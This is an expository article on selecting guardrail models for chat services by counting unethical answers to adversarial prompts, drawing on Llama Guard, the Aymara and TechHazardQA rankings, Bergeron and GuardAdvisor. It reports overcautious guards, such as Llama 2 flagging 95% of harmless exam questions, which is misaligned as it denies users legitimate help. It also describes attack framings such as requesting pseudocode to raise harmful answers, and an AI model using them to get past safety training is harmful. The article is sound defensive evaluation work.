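# Choosing a language model as a guardrail by counting its unethical answers

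## What a guard model does and how a count of unethical answers would choose one

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to a prompt. Developers train the models behind chat services to refuse dangerous or unethical requests, but the models sometimes comply anyway. Some users write adversarial prompts, which are worded to get a harmful answer despite this training. Many operators therefore add a guard, a separate model that inspects prompts, answers or both and can block them. The model it protects, which answers the user, is called the target model. The survey *Safeguarding large language models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2025) defines a guardrail more broadly, as any algorithm that takes in a model's inputs and outputs and determines whether and how to act on the risks in them.

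Nguyen, Kavumba and colleagues point out in *Foundation Models as Guardrails* that a guard works outside the target model, so an operator can update or replace it without retraining the target. One conceivable way to choose a guard is to give several language models the same adversarial prompts, count each model's unethical answers, and install the model with the fewest. "Harmful answer" here means any answer that an evaluator marks as harmful or unethical.

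### One request through a guarded system

Suppose a user types a question into a chat service with guards on both sides of the target model. The first guard, the input filter, checks the prompt before it reaches the target model. If the input filter flags the prompt, the service returns a standard refusal and the target model never runs. Otherwise the target model writes an answer, and the second guard, the output filter, checks it. The service shows the answer to the user only if it passes.

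GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant for questions about public services, has guards on both its input and its output. According to its developers' documentation, *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, an input filter might look for attempts to trick the system or expose its hidden instructions. The output filter looks for personal data, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric, among other things.

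Input and output filters catch different failures. An input filter spares the service from running the target model on a prompt it would refuse anyway, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*. Artificial Analysis made that comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, which publishes some of the guards in it. An output filter can catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking request, but the service may have to hold the text back until the check is done. Some products screen only the prompt or only the answer, while others use a single guard that scores both in one call.

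*GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes the arrangement as two functions. The target model *F* turns a prompt *X* into an answer *S* = *F*(*X*). The guard *G* takes *X* and *S* and returns three labels: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the target model refused. An input filter receives only *X*.

A guard model's label is often based on a numeric score. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) describes a commercial filter that computes a risk score for an answer and lets the answer through if the score is at or below a threshold. If the score is higher, the user gets nothing. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful text and usually more harmless text, so the same guard can be stricter in one product than in another.

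### Three kinds of guard

The simplest guard is an ordinary chat model. The system sends it the user's prompt and blocks the prompt if the model refuses to answer. If the model answers, the system discards the answer and passes the prompt to the target model. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025), an IBM comparison of defences, used the open chat model Vicuna-13b this way as a baseline.

A chat model can also work as a guard if it is instructed to classify text instead of replying to it. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* describes a supervising model that receives a moderation instruction together with the answer under review and returns "accept" or "reject". The paper adds that the model's effectiveness depends heavily on how the instruction is worded. GOV.UK Chat uses guards of this type, and its documentation describes each check as "another call to the LLM". OpenAI's *How to use guardrails*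 warns that a language model used as a guard has the same vulnerabilities as the model it protects, so one adversarial prompt might get past both.

The remaining option is a purpose-built guard, which its developers train to output a verdict and not to converse. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, describe an early and influential example from Meta. They started from Llama2-7b, the smallest of three Llama 2 models, mainly to keep running costs down, and trained it on a classification task whose input has four parts:

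- a policy, in the form of numbered categories of harm, each with a plain description of what is and is not acceptable;
- an instruction to assess either the user's messages or the chat model's messages;
- the conversation itself, which may run over several turns;
- the format in which the verdict must come.

The first line of the guard model's output is "safe" or "unsafe", and if it is "unsafe", a second line lists the codes of the violated categories. In the paper's illustration, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the chat model suggests stealing one from a zoo. The guard model labels the user's message safe and the answer unsafe, with the code for criminal planning, so filtering only the input would not have stopped the exchange.

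Llama Guard also yields a score. "Safe" and "unsafe" are each a single token, the unit in which a language model produces text, so the probability of the first token is the probability of the verdict, and an operator can set a threshold on it. If a guard replies only in words, ordinary software has to turn them into a decision. *Safety Context Injection* (2026) uses pattern matching to extract the risk categories and one of three labels, "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial".

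For training data, Inan and colleagues took opening messages from a public Anthropic dataset, had an internal Llama model write both cooperative and refusing answers to them, and asked Meta's red team (staff who probe models for weaknesses) to label the results. They used three quarters of the 13,997 labelled prompts and answers for training. The policy had six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and criminal planning. In some training examples, the team deleted the violated category from the policy and changed the correct verdict to "safe". This was meant to teach the model to apply the policy it is given, so that an operator could change what it flags by dropping or rewriting a category, without retraining it.

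On a measure that summarises accuracy across all thresholds, where 1 is perfect, Llama Guard scored 0.945 on Meta's own test prompts and OpenAI's moderation service scored 0.764. Llama Guard had an advantage because the prompts were labelled under its own policy. On OpenAI's test set, OpenAI's service scored slightly higher, at 0.856 to Llama Guard's 0.847.

### The selection rule

Stated as a procedure, choosing a guard by its unethical answers takes four steps:

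1. Fix a set of adversarial prompts, the same for every candidate.
2. Put every prompt to every candidate and keep the answers.
3. Have a judge, which may be a person, a keyword list or another language model, mark each answer as harmful or not.
4. Divide each candidate's harmful answers by the number of prompts, which gives its harmful-answer rate, and take the candidate with the lowest rate.

There is no known published account of a deployment that chose its guard this way, so the procedure is inferred from how people use safety rankings. These rankings usually call the harmful-answer rate the attack success rate. Microsoft, for example, tells customers they can use its leaderboards to find the safest model by attack success rate, where lower is better. The rates come from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests that Microsoft uses as a proxy for model safety. Microsoft's advice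 is about choosing the model that serves the user, and it tells customers to look for the safest model at a given level of quality, a condition missing from the rule of simply choosing the model with the fewest unethical answers.

The nearest published use of the rule is in nursing. In *Cloud-Based and Locally Deployed Language Models in Nursing and Health Care*, Sblendorio, Dentamaro and colleagues (2026) put 17 language models through a safety screen before any other test. Experts scored each model on a seven-point scale for patient safety, bias, calculation, refusal of unsafe questions under progressively stronger adversarial prompting, and other criteria. To pass, a model needed an average of at least 6 and no score below 5, and 11 of the 17 failed. But the team was looking for an assistant for nurses rather than a guard model, and resistance to adversarial prompts was one of several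 criteria.

Developers who have recorded how they chose a guard compared the options on the filtering task. The GOV.UK Chat team's decision record of July 2024, *Output guardrails* (2024), compares three designs for the output filter: several model calls with one check each, a single call that combines the checks, and a model fine-tuned on examples. The team chose a single call to GPT-4o, then a recent OpenAI model, because tests showed good accuracy at lower cost and with less delay, and because the live pilot was close. The team also singled out false alarms as something to watch in the pilot. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (2025) reports a trial of the mental-health chatbot Woebot, whose developers wanted an input filter to catch off-topic messages. They fine-tuned a small classifier on labelled messages, and it did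 better than a prompt with a few examples.

### Why the rule appeals

Counting unethical answers requires no harmless prompts and no connection to the target model. It also requires little human labour if a language model judges the answers.

Choosing a guard model by its count of unethical answers may not require a new test. Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* page lists 81 models' answers to 400 requests, with a classifier's verdict on each answer, so an operator could find the model with the lowest rate of harmful answers in an afternoon. However, this test puts each request to the model directly, whereas the original HarmBench applies 16 attack methods to the requests. A low count therefore shows only that a model refuses plain harmful requests, not that it resists adversarial prompts. Stanford AIMS also marks the benchmark as saturated, meaning that it no longer separates the best models well.

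The more interesting reason is an inference: a model that resists bad requests seems likely to recognise them. If the guard's refusal is itself the block signal, the inference is nearly a matter of definition. Each harmful answer to an adversarial prompt is a prompt that the filter would have let through. (The match is not exact, since a model can give a harmless, evasive answer without refusing, and the filter would pass that prompt too.)

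The inference from few unethical answers to a good guard is an empirical claim when the guard is a chat model instructed to classify, and there is some evidence against it. *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (2025) gave eight models the same set of unethical persuasion tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best at refusing them but also used unethical tactics significantly more, and across the study refusal did not predict how much a model used such tactics. This result is about a model's own conduct, so it is only indirect evidence of how well the model can classify someone else's prompt. A comparison by Liu and colleagues tested models as guards, though it did not measure refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's combined score for catching harmful prompts and letting harmless ones through averaged 54% over six test sets, against 70% for GPT-4o and 78% for WildGuard, a much smaller model built to be a guard.

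The rule can also err in the opposite direction, by ranking a purpose-built guard too low. Inan and colleagues caution that Llama Guard may produce unethical or unsafe text if used as a chat model, because it had no safety training for conversation. It could therefore rank near the bottom on a count of unethical answers, although its job never requires it to answer a user.

### Measuring a guard on both kinds of prompt

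A guard can make two kinds of error, and a test needs harmful and harmless prompts to reveal both. Every prompt in such a test falls into one of four cells:

| | Guard flags the prompt | Guard lets the prompt pass |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful prompt** | *a*: caught | *b*: missed |
| **Harmless prompt** | *c*: false alarm | *d*: correctly passed |

The detection rate, or recall, is the share of harmful prompts that the guard flags, *a* / (*a* + *b*). The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless prompts that it flags, *c* / (*c* + *d*). Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, *a* / (*a* + *c*). Many comparisons combine the detection rate and precision into the F1 score, 2*a* / (2*a* + *b* + *c*). Blocking or refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal.

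A count of harmful answers to adversarial prompts uses only the top row, as do some figures from live services. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports 508 attempts to trick the assistant during two pilots and credits the guards with preventing all of them. That is encouraging, but it does not show how many ordinary questions the guards blocked.

An invented example shows how much can depend on the bottom row. An operator plans to use the refusals of one of three chat models, A, B or C, as an input filter. Each model receives 200 adversarial prompts and 200 ordinary ones. On the adversarial prompts, A gives no harmful answers, B gives 6 and C gives 10, and each refuses the rest. On the ordinary prompts, A refuses all 200, B refuses 8 and C refuses 1.

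| Invented candidate | Harmful-answer rate | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0.67 |
| B | 3% | 97% | 4% | 96.0% | 0.97 |
| C | 5% | 95% | 0.5% | 99.5% | 0.97 |

The operator following the selection rule installs A, and the service then refuses every request. A one-line program that returns "I cannot help with that" would have tied with A. Microsoft's condition about quality would rule out A, since a model that refuses everything fails any test of quality. It would not help much in choosing between B and C, which may be equally good at conversation.

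The rule favours B over C by four answers, a difference that could easily be chance in a sample of this size. Even if the difference is real, B is not clearly the better filter, because it catches four more harmful prompts than C but also blocks seven more ordinary ones. Artificial Analysis advises operators to consider which error would do their product more harm. It suggests leaning towards catching more in clinical tools and child safety, and towards blocking less in consumer chat and creative software. On the even mix of prompts in this test, B is the better choice if missing a harmful prompt is more than 1.75 times as bad as blocking an ordinary one. If only one prompt in a hundred is harmful, a miss would have to be about 173 times as bad.

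## Ranking chat models by their unethical answers: the Aymara and TechHazardQA tests

The Aymara LLM Risk and Responsibility Matrix, described in *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025), covers 20 commercial models and ten types of harm. It is one of the broader published rankings that an operator could use to choose a guard. Contreras works for Aymara, the American start-up that makes the testing software, and the ranking is partly meant to demonstrate it.

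### From written policies to prompts

Each type of harm has a policy, a few plain English sentences stating what a model must not do. The self-harm policy, for example, forbids any encouragement or assistance and calls for supportive language instead. Contreras based the policies on safety research, the usage rules of large AI companies and laws such as the EU's AI Act. Aymara's software gives a language model each policy and a general description of the chat models under test, and the language model writes 25 prompts meant to draw out answers that break the policy. For hate speech, copyright and sexual content, Contreras also supplied hand-written example prompts.

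In May and June 2025, Contreras gave each of the 20 models all 250 prompts. The same Aymara model that had written the prompts then compared each of the 5,000 answers with the policy and marked the answer safe or unsafe. Contreras keeps most of the prompts private so that developers cannot train their models on them. The published samples are mostly blunt or thinly disguised questions, not elaborate attacks.

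A model can give a safe answer in this test without refusing. One prompt asked for song lyrics in a famous singer's name. Amazon's Nova Premier wrote a song but added that it was an original creation, and the rater marked the answer safe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro presented its song as a leak from the singer's next album, and the rater marked it unsafe. Neither model refused, so an input filter that relied on either model's refusals would have let the request through.

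In another published example, the "safe" answer from Amazon's Nova Lite is a notice that content filters had blocked the text. Part of a model's score may therefore come from its provider's filter rather than the model.

### How far the AI rater agreed with people

Contreras checked the rater in two steps. First, a second AI system searched for prompts on which the rater had applied the policy inconsistently across models' answers. Contreras dropped the 24 it found, which left 226 prompts and 4,520 answers. Then one person marked a sample of 226 answers without seeing the rater's verdicts and agreed with the rater on 93% of them. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement expected by chance, was 0.85 out of a possible 1.

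The published precision and recall imply that the rater missed about 7 of the roughly 80 harmful answers in the sample and marked about 9 of the roughly 146 safe answers as harmful. This accuracy is respectable for a general comparison, but the false positives are a problem for a rule based on finding rates near zero. If they were spread evenly across safe answers, a model that never gave a harmful answer would still show a rate of about 6%.

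The rater's false marks are not spread evenly. Twelve models had perfect scores on misinformation, so the rater marked none of their 264 answers on that topic as harmful. It probably makes more false marks where the policy leaves more room for judgement.

The human check also covered only about 11 answers per model, too few to show whether the rater was more lenient with some models than with others. The sample came from prompts that had passed the consistency check, so agreement on the original 250 would probably have been lower.

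### The order of the models depends on the harms

Contreras reports the share of safe answers, and subtracting it from 100% gives the harmful-answer rate. Averaged over the ten types of harm, the rate runs from 13.8% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 to 47.6% for Cohere's Command R. The types of harm differ even more than the models do:

| Type of harm | Average harmful-answer rate | Lowest rate of any model | Highest rate of any model |
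|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 4.3% | 0% | 22.7% |
| Malicious use | 8.2% | 0% | 32.0% |
| Hate speech and bias | 8.9% | 0% | 31.8% |
| Illegal activities | 15.4% | 0% | 48.0% |
| Self-harm | 20.5% | 0% | 50.0% |
| Copyright violation | 23.4% | 0% | 72.7% |
| Child and animal abuse | 25.0% | 4.3% | 56.5% |
| Sexually explicit content | 40.0% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 46.2% | 10.0% | 80.0% |
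| Privacy and impersonation | 75.7% | 54.5% | 90.9% |

The high rates near the bottom partly reflect how the policies define harm. For example, medical or legal advice without a disclaimer breaks the policy. A chat model can comply by adding one, but an input filter can only block the question or let it through. Contreras suggests that developers may see impersonation of public figures as creative or satirical, and so restrict it less.

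The order of the models changes between types of harm. The model in 19th place overall gave no harmful answers on misinformation, while those in 11th to 13th place (Mistral Small, Mistral Large 2 and xAI's Grok 3) each gave at least one. On privacy and impersonation, Grok 3 gave harmful answers to 13 of the 22 prompts, while the models in second to sixth place each gave 15. Some of these differences are only one or two answers, so chance may explain much of the change in order.

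Small changes are enough to decide who comes first, however. Contreras's summary figures fix every model's score on privacy and impersonation, so it is possible to recalculate the averages without that category:

| Model | Harmful-answer rate, all ten types | Harmful-answer rate without privacy and impersonation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 13.8% | 9.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.0% | 8.0% |
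| Nova Premier | 14.4% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.5% | 8.5% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 14.7% | 8.8% |

Claude Haiku 3.5 drops from first place to fifth, so an operator applying the selection rule would install a different model depending on whether requests like the one for song lyrics belong in the test.

Contreras also tested whether any two models differed by more than chance would explain. After a correction for the large number of pairs, none did, including Claude Haiku 3.5 and Command R, which are 34 points apart. This result is misleading for models at opposite ends of the ranking, because the test used ten scores per model, one for each type of harm, and these vary so much within each model that they hide differences between models. Calculated from individual answers, the 34-point gap is about eight standard errors, far too large to be chance. But the top five models are within 0.9 points of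 one another, or about two answers out of 226.

### Asking for pseudocode instead of text

An older test showed a clearer change in ranking. In *How (un)ethical are instruction-centric responses of LLMs?*, Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2024) put TechHazardQA, a set of about 1,850 harmful questions on seven technology-related topics, to four open models: Meta's Llama-2-13b and Llama-2-7b, and Mistral AI's Mistral-V2 and Mixtral 8x7B. Mistral-V2, one of the tested models, also wrote the questions, and the team removed the harmless ones by hand. Each model answered every question once in ordinary text and once as pseudocode, an informal outline of a computer program.

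The team used GPT-4 to judge each answer, asking it to reply yes or no to whether the text met ethical standards or raised ethical concerns. The question is ambiguous, since "yes" could mean either. Still, three engineering students checked 30% of the answers, and their judgements matched GPT-4's in 97.5% of cases. The paper does not break down the disagreements by model or type of error, so it is unclear whether GPT-4 was too strict or too lenient.

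According to the paper's abstract, asking for pseudocode raised harmful answers by about 2 to 38 percentage points. The detailed results vary more than that. The table gives each model's harmful-answer rate, calculated as the average of the seven topics:

| Model | Text | Pseudocode | Pseudocode, with an example in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13b | 11% | 46% | 53% |
| Llama-2-7b | 25% | 83% | 74% |
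| Mistral-V2 | 65% | 62% | 84% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 86% | 69% | 86% |

The ranking was only partly the same in both formats. Llama-2-13b had the lowest average rate of unethical answers in each, although Mistral-V2 did slightly better on pseudocode about social media. Llama-2-7b went from second-lowest to highest, both on average and in each of the seven topics. Its rate rose by 43 to 68 points, depending on the topic, while Mixtral's fell in every topic.

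An operator who used the text answers to choose among the other three models would have picked Llama-2-7b, which led by a wide margin. But that model would have given the most harmful answers of the three when users asked for pseudocode. Adding an example to the pseudocode prompt restored the original order. All four models are old, and newer ones may handle code requests more consistently. But the results show that a ranking can depend on how the test questions are phrased, even when the differences between models are much too large to be chance.

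### Counting harms by severity

A plain count gives every harmful answer the same weight. In the Aymara test, a missing disclaimer counts as much as practical help with child abuse. A model with a lower count can therefore be more dangerous than one with a higher count if its failures are more serious.

Banerjee and colleagues' results may include a case of this. They also used a reward model, a model trained to rate the quality of answers, to estimate how harmful each answer was. On cybersecurity questions, 94% of Llama-2-7b's pseudocode answers were harmful, compared with 75% of Mixtral's. But Llama-2-7b had the lowest average harmfulness score of the four models, 2.8, and Mixtral had the highest, 4.7. The scale has no natural unit and the reward model was not built to measure real damage, so the result is only suggestive.

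Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Ethical and Safety Gaps in LLMs*, propose a formula that takes severity into account, the Relative Danger Coefficient (RDC). They used it to compare GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models. The formula sorts a model's *N* answers into four groups:

- good answers, which add nothing to the score;
- *U* uncertain answers, which hint vaguely at something unsafe;
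- *P* partially unsafe answers, which give some useful detail;
- *D* directly unsafe answers, which give full instructions.

With the authors' weights, the score is:

RDC = min(100, ⌈100 × (1.2*U* + 2.7*P* + 5*D*) / (5*N*)⌉ + *C* + *S* + *R* + *A*)

The half-brackets mean rounding up. The last four terms are penalties: *C* for inconsistent answers to the same question (up to 15 points), *S* for especially dangerous content (up to 10), *R* for giving in when a user rewords a request (up to 12), and *A* for giving in to adversarial prompts (up to 20).

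In the paper's worked example, a model gives 20 answers: 10 good, 5 uncertain, 3 partially unsafe and 2 directly unsafe. The weighted part of the score is 24.1, rounded up to 25, and penalties add another 25, for a total of 50. A plain count of harmful answers would give from 10% to 50%, depending on how many of the last three groups it includes.

The formula is more informative than a count, but it relies on several arbitrary choices. The exact weights can change which model ranks as more dangerous, although Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen, who settled on them after pilot tests, argue that they matter little as long as worse answers weigh more. Suppose that, out of 100 answers, one model gives 20 vague hints and another gives 6 sets of full instructions. Before penalties, the first scores 5 and the second 6. If a hint weighed 2.0 instead of 1.2, the weights would stay in the same order, but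 the first model would score 8 and rank as the more dangerous.

The penalties matter even more. Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen suggest a 10-point penalty if some adversarial prompts draw out mildly unsafe content, which is as much as the formula adds when 10 of 100 answers give full instructions. The penalties can also count a failure twice, because an answer to a successful adversarial prompt may already be among the unsafe answers. In the manual tests, a single person classified the answers.

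A severity score for a guard would make more sense if it weighted the prompts rather than the candidate's own answers. Users never see what a guard would have written, so the danger lies in the requests it lets through and in what the target model does with them.

### How much 100 prompts can tell

Even with a perfect judge and an agreed definition of harm, a small test leaves a lot of uncertainty about a model's true rate, which is the share of its answers that would be harmful over an unlimited supply of similar prompts.

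If a candidate gives no harmful answers to 100 prompts, its true rate of harmful answers could still plausibly be near 3%. A model with a 3% rate would have just under a 5% chance of producing this result (0.97 multiplied by itself 100 times). As a rule of thumb, when a test finds no harmful answers, the upper limit of the true rate at 95% confidence is about 3 divided by the number of prompts. The rule is less accurate for very small tests, but their limits are wide anyway. A perfect score on Aymara's 22 misinformation prompts is compatible with a true rate of almost 13%.

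Now compare one model that gives 2 harmful answers in 100 with another that gives 5. The second rate is two and a half times the first, but the ranges of plausible true rates overlap heavily:

| Harmful answers in 100 prompts | 95% confidence interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 3.0% (one-sided) |
| 2 | 0.2% to 7.0% |
| 5 | 1.6% to 11.3% |

If the two models were equally safe, chance would split seven harmful answers at least as unevenly as five to two about 44% of the time. A prompt-by-prompt comparison can be more sensitive, because both models face the same prompts. But even if the second model also failed both prompts that the first model failed, its three other failures would leave a split that chance produces 25% of the time. An operator would need roughly 600 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between harmful-answer rates of 2% and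 5%.

AIMS lists results for 81 models on each of two other tests: *SimpleSafetyTests*, which has 100 blunt requests about severe harms, and *Anthropic Red Team*, which has 995 adversarial prompts. With 995 prompts, rates of 2% and 5% would mean about 20 and 50 harmful answers, a difference that chance would almost never produce. However, AIMS marks both tests as saturated, along with HarmBench.

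More prompts also don't correct a judge's mistakes. GPT-4's 2.5% disagreement with the students hardly matters when two models are 40 points apart, but it matters a great deal when they are 3 points apart, especially if the judge is harsher on one model's style of answer.

### The lowest count flatters the winner

Choosing the candidate with the lowest count adds another bias, because the rule tends to pick one that got lucky on the test. If ten candidates all have a true rate of 5%, each has about a 12% chance of giving 2 or fewer harmful answers to 100 prompts. The winner will therefore show a rate of 2% or less about 72% of the time (1 − 0.88^10). On average, it will give about 2 harmful answers in the test and about 5 in the next 100 similar prompts.

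The bias grows with the number of candidates. If 81 models all had a true rate of 5%, there would be a chance of about 38% that at least one gave no harmful answers to 100 prompts. These calculations assume the models fail independently. If they tend to fail on the same prompts, lucky scores are less common and the bias is smaller.

In the Aymara ranking, Claude Haiku 3.5 leads Claude Sonnet 4 by 0.2 points, which is less than half an answer. The lead could easily disappear on a new set of prompts. An operator can reduce the bias by retesting the few best candidates on new prompts and comparing them using only the new results.

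## A second chat model that reviews each prompt: the Bergeron experiments

The rankings above cover only the models' own answers. *Bergeron* (Pisano, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested three chat models on the same adversarial prompts, both alone and as guards. The experiment is small, and newer models have long since replaced all three, but it allows a direct check of the selection rule.

### How the second model intervenes

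Bergeron links two ordinary chat models, the target model and a guard that acts as its "conscience". Neither needs extra training. A prompt passes through four steps:

1. The guard reads the prompt, along with a list of general warning signs and two worked examples. It writes a short explanation and then a verdict.
2. If the guard finds the prompt adversarial, the system adds the guard's critique to it as a message from the target's conscience. Otherwise the prompt goes on unchanged.
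3. The target model answers.
4. The guard reviews the answer in the same way. If it objects, the target model receives the answer and the critique and writes a corrected version, which goes to the user without another check.

The guard never blocks anything. It can only warn the target model and ask for a correction.

The idea came from a pattern the team saw in all the models. They often end a harmful answer with a warning, and after the warning they rarely add anything harmful. Let *U* be the event that the next token is harmful, *D* the event that a warning has already appeared, and *C* the text so far. The team expects that

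P(*U* | *D*, *C*) < P(*U* | *C*)

Bergeron therefore puts the warning before the answer. The experiments test the whole system, so they do not confirm the inequality or show how much each of the two checks contributes.

### Three models, alone and as guards

The three models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, and Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had received little safety training. The team tested each model alone and five pairs of target and guard on 96 adversarial prompts. The prompts followed 15 templates, most written by the team, and covered topics such as violence, illegal substances and harmful advice.

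Two team members judged every answer independently. They counted an answer as harmful if it contained harmful information that was not already in the prompt, even if the information was wrong. They agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.79. The team also tried GPT-4 as a judge but left its verdicts out of the main results because it often overestimated the number of harmful answers, by up to 20%.

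The table gives the harmful-answer rates:

| Target model | No guard | Guard: GPT-3.5 | Guard: Llama 2 | Guard: Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 47.5% | 6% | 3% | 16% |
| Llama 2 | 50.5% | not tested | 7% | not tested |
| Mistral | 72.5% | not tested | not tested | 29.5% |

Every pair did much better than its target model alone. Pisano and colleagues conclude that the system helped against all 15 types of prompt, but their detailed results include two exceptions. Mistral's rate on one type rose from 60% to 100% when it guarded itself, and Llama 2's rose from 10% to 30% on another. Each type had only five prompts, so chance could explain both increases.

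Only GPT-3.5 worked with all three guards, so the first row is the fairest test of the selection rule. The rule would choose GPT-3.5 as the guard because it had the lowest rate of harmful answers alone, but fewer harmful answers remained when Llama 2 was the guard (three against six). Both differences are tiny. Without a guard, GPT-3.5 gave about three fewer harmful answers than Llama 2, and two equally good guards would split nine harmful answers at least as unevenly as six to three about half the time. One template also strongly affected the result, because its five prompts produced four of the six harmful answers that remained with GPT-3.5 as the guard.

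The data therefore cannot show whether the model that was safest on its own was also the best guard. They do give the rule some support at the other end of the ranking. Mistral gave the most harmful answers on its own, and the most also remained when it guarded GPT-3.5. There were 15, compared with three when Llama 2 was the guard, and that gap is probably too large to be chance.

A guard's measured performance also depends on the target model. With Mistral as the guard, the harmful-answer rate was 29.5% when Mistral was also the target but 16% when the target was GPT-3.5. Pisano and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5's tendency to add warnings made its harmful answers easier for Mistral to detect. GPT-3.5 also had a much lower harmful-answer rate before the guard was added.

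### The cost on harmless prompts

The team used two sets of harmless prompts. The first put ordinary topics, such as planning a birthday party, into the same templates as the adversarial prompts. The second was 285 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used test for language models. In the figures below, a prompt counts as flagged if the guard flagged either the prompt or the answer.

| Guard | Detection rate | False-alarm rate, harmless topics in adversarial templates | False-alarm rate, exam questions | F1 on the templated prompts |
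|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 83% | 21% | 1% | 0.82 |
| Llama 2 | 97% | 85% | 95% | 0.69 |
| Mistral | 79% | 7% | 4% | 0.85 |

GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 gave almost the same number of harmful answers when tested alone, but as guards, GPT-3.5 flagged 1% of the exam questions and Llama 2 flagged 95%. Their counts of harmful answers did not predict this difference, which is far too large to be chance. Mistral gave by far the most harmful answers but narrowly had the best F1 score. Llama 2 sometimes invented harmful content and then objected to it.

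In a service where one prompt in 100 is adversarial and the rest resemble the exam questions, about 1% of Llama 2's flags would be correct. The share would be about 17% for Mistral and a little under half for GPT-3.5, although the GPT-3.5 figure is based on about three false alarms.

A false alarm in Bergeron is less of a problem than a refusal, because the target model still answers. However, the team did not grade the exam answers, so it is unclear whether unnecessary warnings made them worse. Some target models, more often the smaller ones, misinterpreted the critique and only acknowledged it in their reply.

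The extra computation can be modest. On adversarial prompts, the target model ran 1.2 times on average. Pisano and colleagues estimate that guarding GPT-3.5 with Mistral takes about 28% more computation than running GPT-3.5 alone, assuming that GPT-3.5 is 25 times Mistral's size. By the same arithmetic, the guard's two checks add only about 8% when neither flags a problem.

Llama 2's false alarms may reflect its developer's approach as well as its age. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open models and found that Llama models tend to give fewer harmful answers but refuse more harmless prompts, while DeepSeek and Qwen models tend to do the opposite. These tendencies were stable across model generations and sizes. The study did not test the models as guards, though.

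### Recognising a harmful prompt and refusing it

Mistral gave harmful answers to almost three quarters of the adversarial prompts but, when used as a guard, flagged 79% of them. Newer models show the same gap. *SDGO* (Ding, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gave seven models 500 adversarial prompts, once to answer and once to classify as harmful or not. Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-72B recognised all 500 as harmful but resisted only 21% of them when asked to answer.

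In a second comparison from the same study, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 34% of a set of adversarial prompts, and Qwen2.5-7B to 81%. The published breakdown implies that Llama recognised about 72% of the prompts as harmful and Qwen about 75%, assuming that all the figures cover the same set. An operator who chose the model with fewer harmful answers would therefore pick Llama and get no better detection. The comparison used only harmful prompts, so it does not show how often either model would flag harmless ones.

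One model may be enough to benefit from this gap. In *Why Not Act on What You Know?*, Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2025) instructed models to analyse each prompt for danger before answering it. Across seven kinds of attack, the average success rate fell from 57% to 1% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 67% to 1% for Qwen2.5-7B. They counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no phrase from a list of refusals, which is a crude measure of harm. Still, the result fits Bergeron's finding that GPT-3.5 could prevent most of its own harmful answers when it also worked as the guard.

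### GuardAdvisor: a guard trained to advise

GuardAdvisor, which Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, is a purpose-built guard that also warns the target model instead of blocking the prompt. It checks only the prompt and outputs a label, "harmful" or "harmless", with a short explanation.

A harmless prompt can also carry a note about one of two other problems. One is honesty, for example when a user asks for live weather data that the target model cannot access. The other is robustness, when typing errors or odd formatting might confuse the target. If the prompt is harmless and has neither problem, the target receives it unchanged. Otherwise the system adds the explanation to the prompt:

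*S* = *F*(*A* + *X*)

Here *A* is the guard's advice; *F*, *X* and *S* are the target model, prompt and answer, as before.

The team trained GuardAdvisor from Qwen2.5-7B on about 208,000 prompts from more than 55 public datasets, with explanations written by the language model DeepSeek-R1. In the first stage, the guard learned to imitate these examples. In the second, it earned a reward only if a judge model found the label correct and the explanation consistent with it. The team added the consistency check because a simpler reward based on keywords gave the full reward to contradictory outputs, such as a "harmless" label followed by reasons why the prompt was harmful.

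After the first stage, the guard was right on 98% of harmful prompts but only 69% of harmless ones. The second stage, with a broader and better balanced mix of prompts, changed these figures to 86% and 95%. The gain on harmless prompts therefore came with many more missed harmful ones. (For GuardAdvisor, an inconsistent explanation also counts as an error, so these are not exactly detection and false-alarm figures.)

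On the full test of 8,774 prompts, GuardAdvisor averaged 90.5% accuracy over the two kinds, about the same as the best purpose-built guards in the comparison and slightly below GPT-4o's 91.4%. Some test prompts came from datasets that also supplied separate training examples, which may have favoured GuardAdvisor.

Accurate labels did not guarantee useful advice. Huang and colleagues had an AI judge compare GPT-4o-mini's answers with and without advice from three guards, on harmless prompts with honesty or robustness problems:

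| Source of advice | Honesty: advised answer won | Honesty: original won | Robustness: advised answer won | Robustness: original won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54% | 44% | 39% | 59% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64% | 34% | 46% | 52% |
| GuardAdvisor | 69% | 28% | 63% | 34% |

GPT-4o had the highest accuracy of the three but gave the least useful advice, and on robustness its advice did more harm than good. The honesty result needs some caution because the judge was told to value admitting limitations above solving the user's problem, and the advice encourages admitting limitations.

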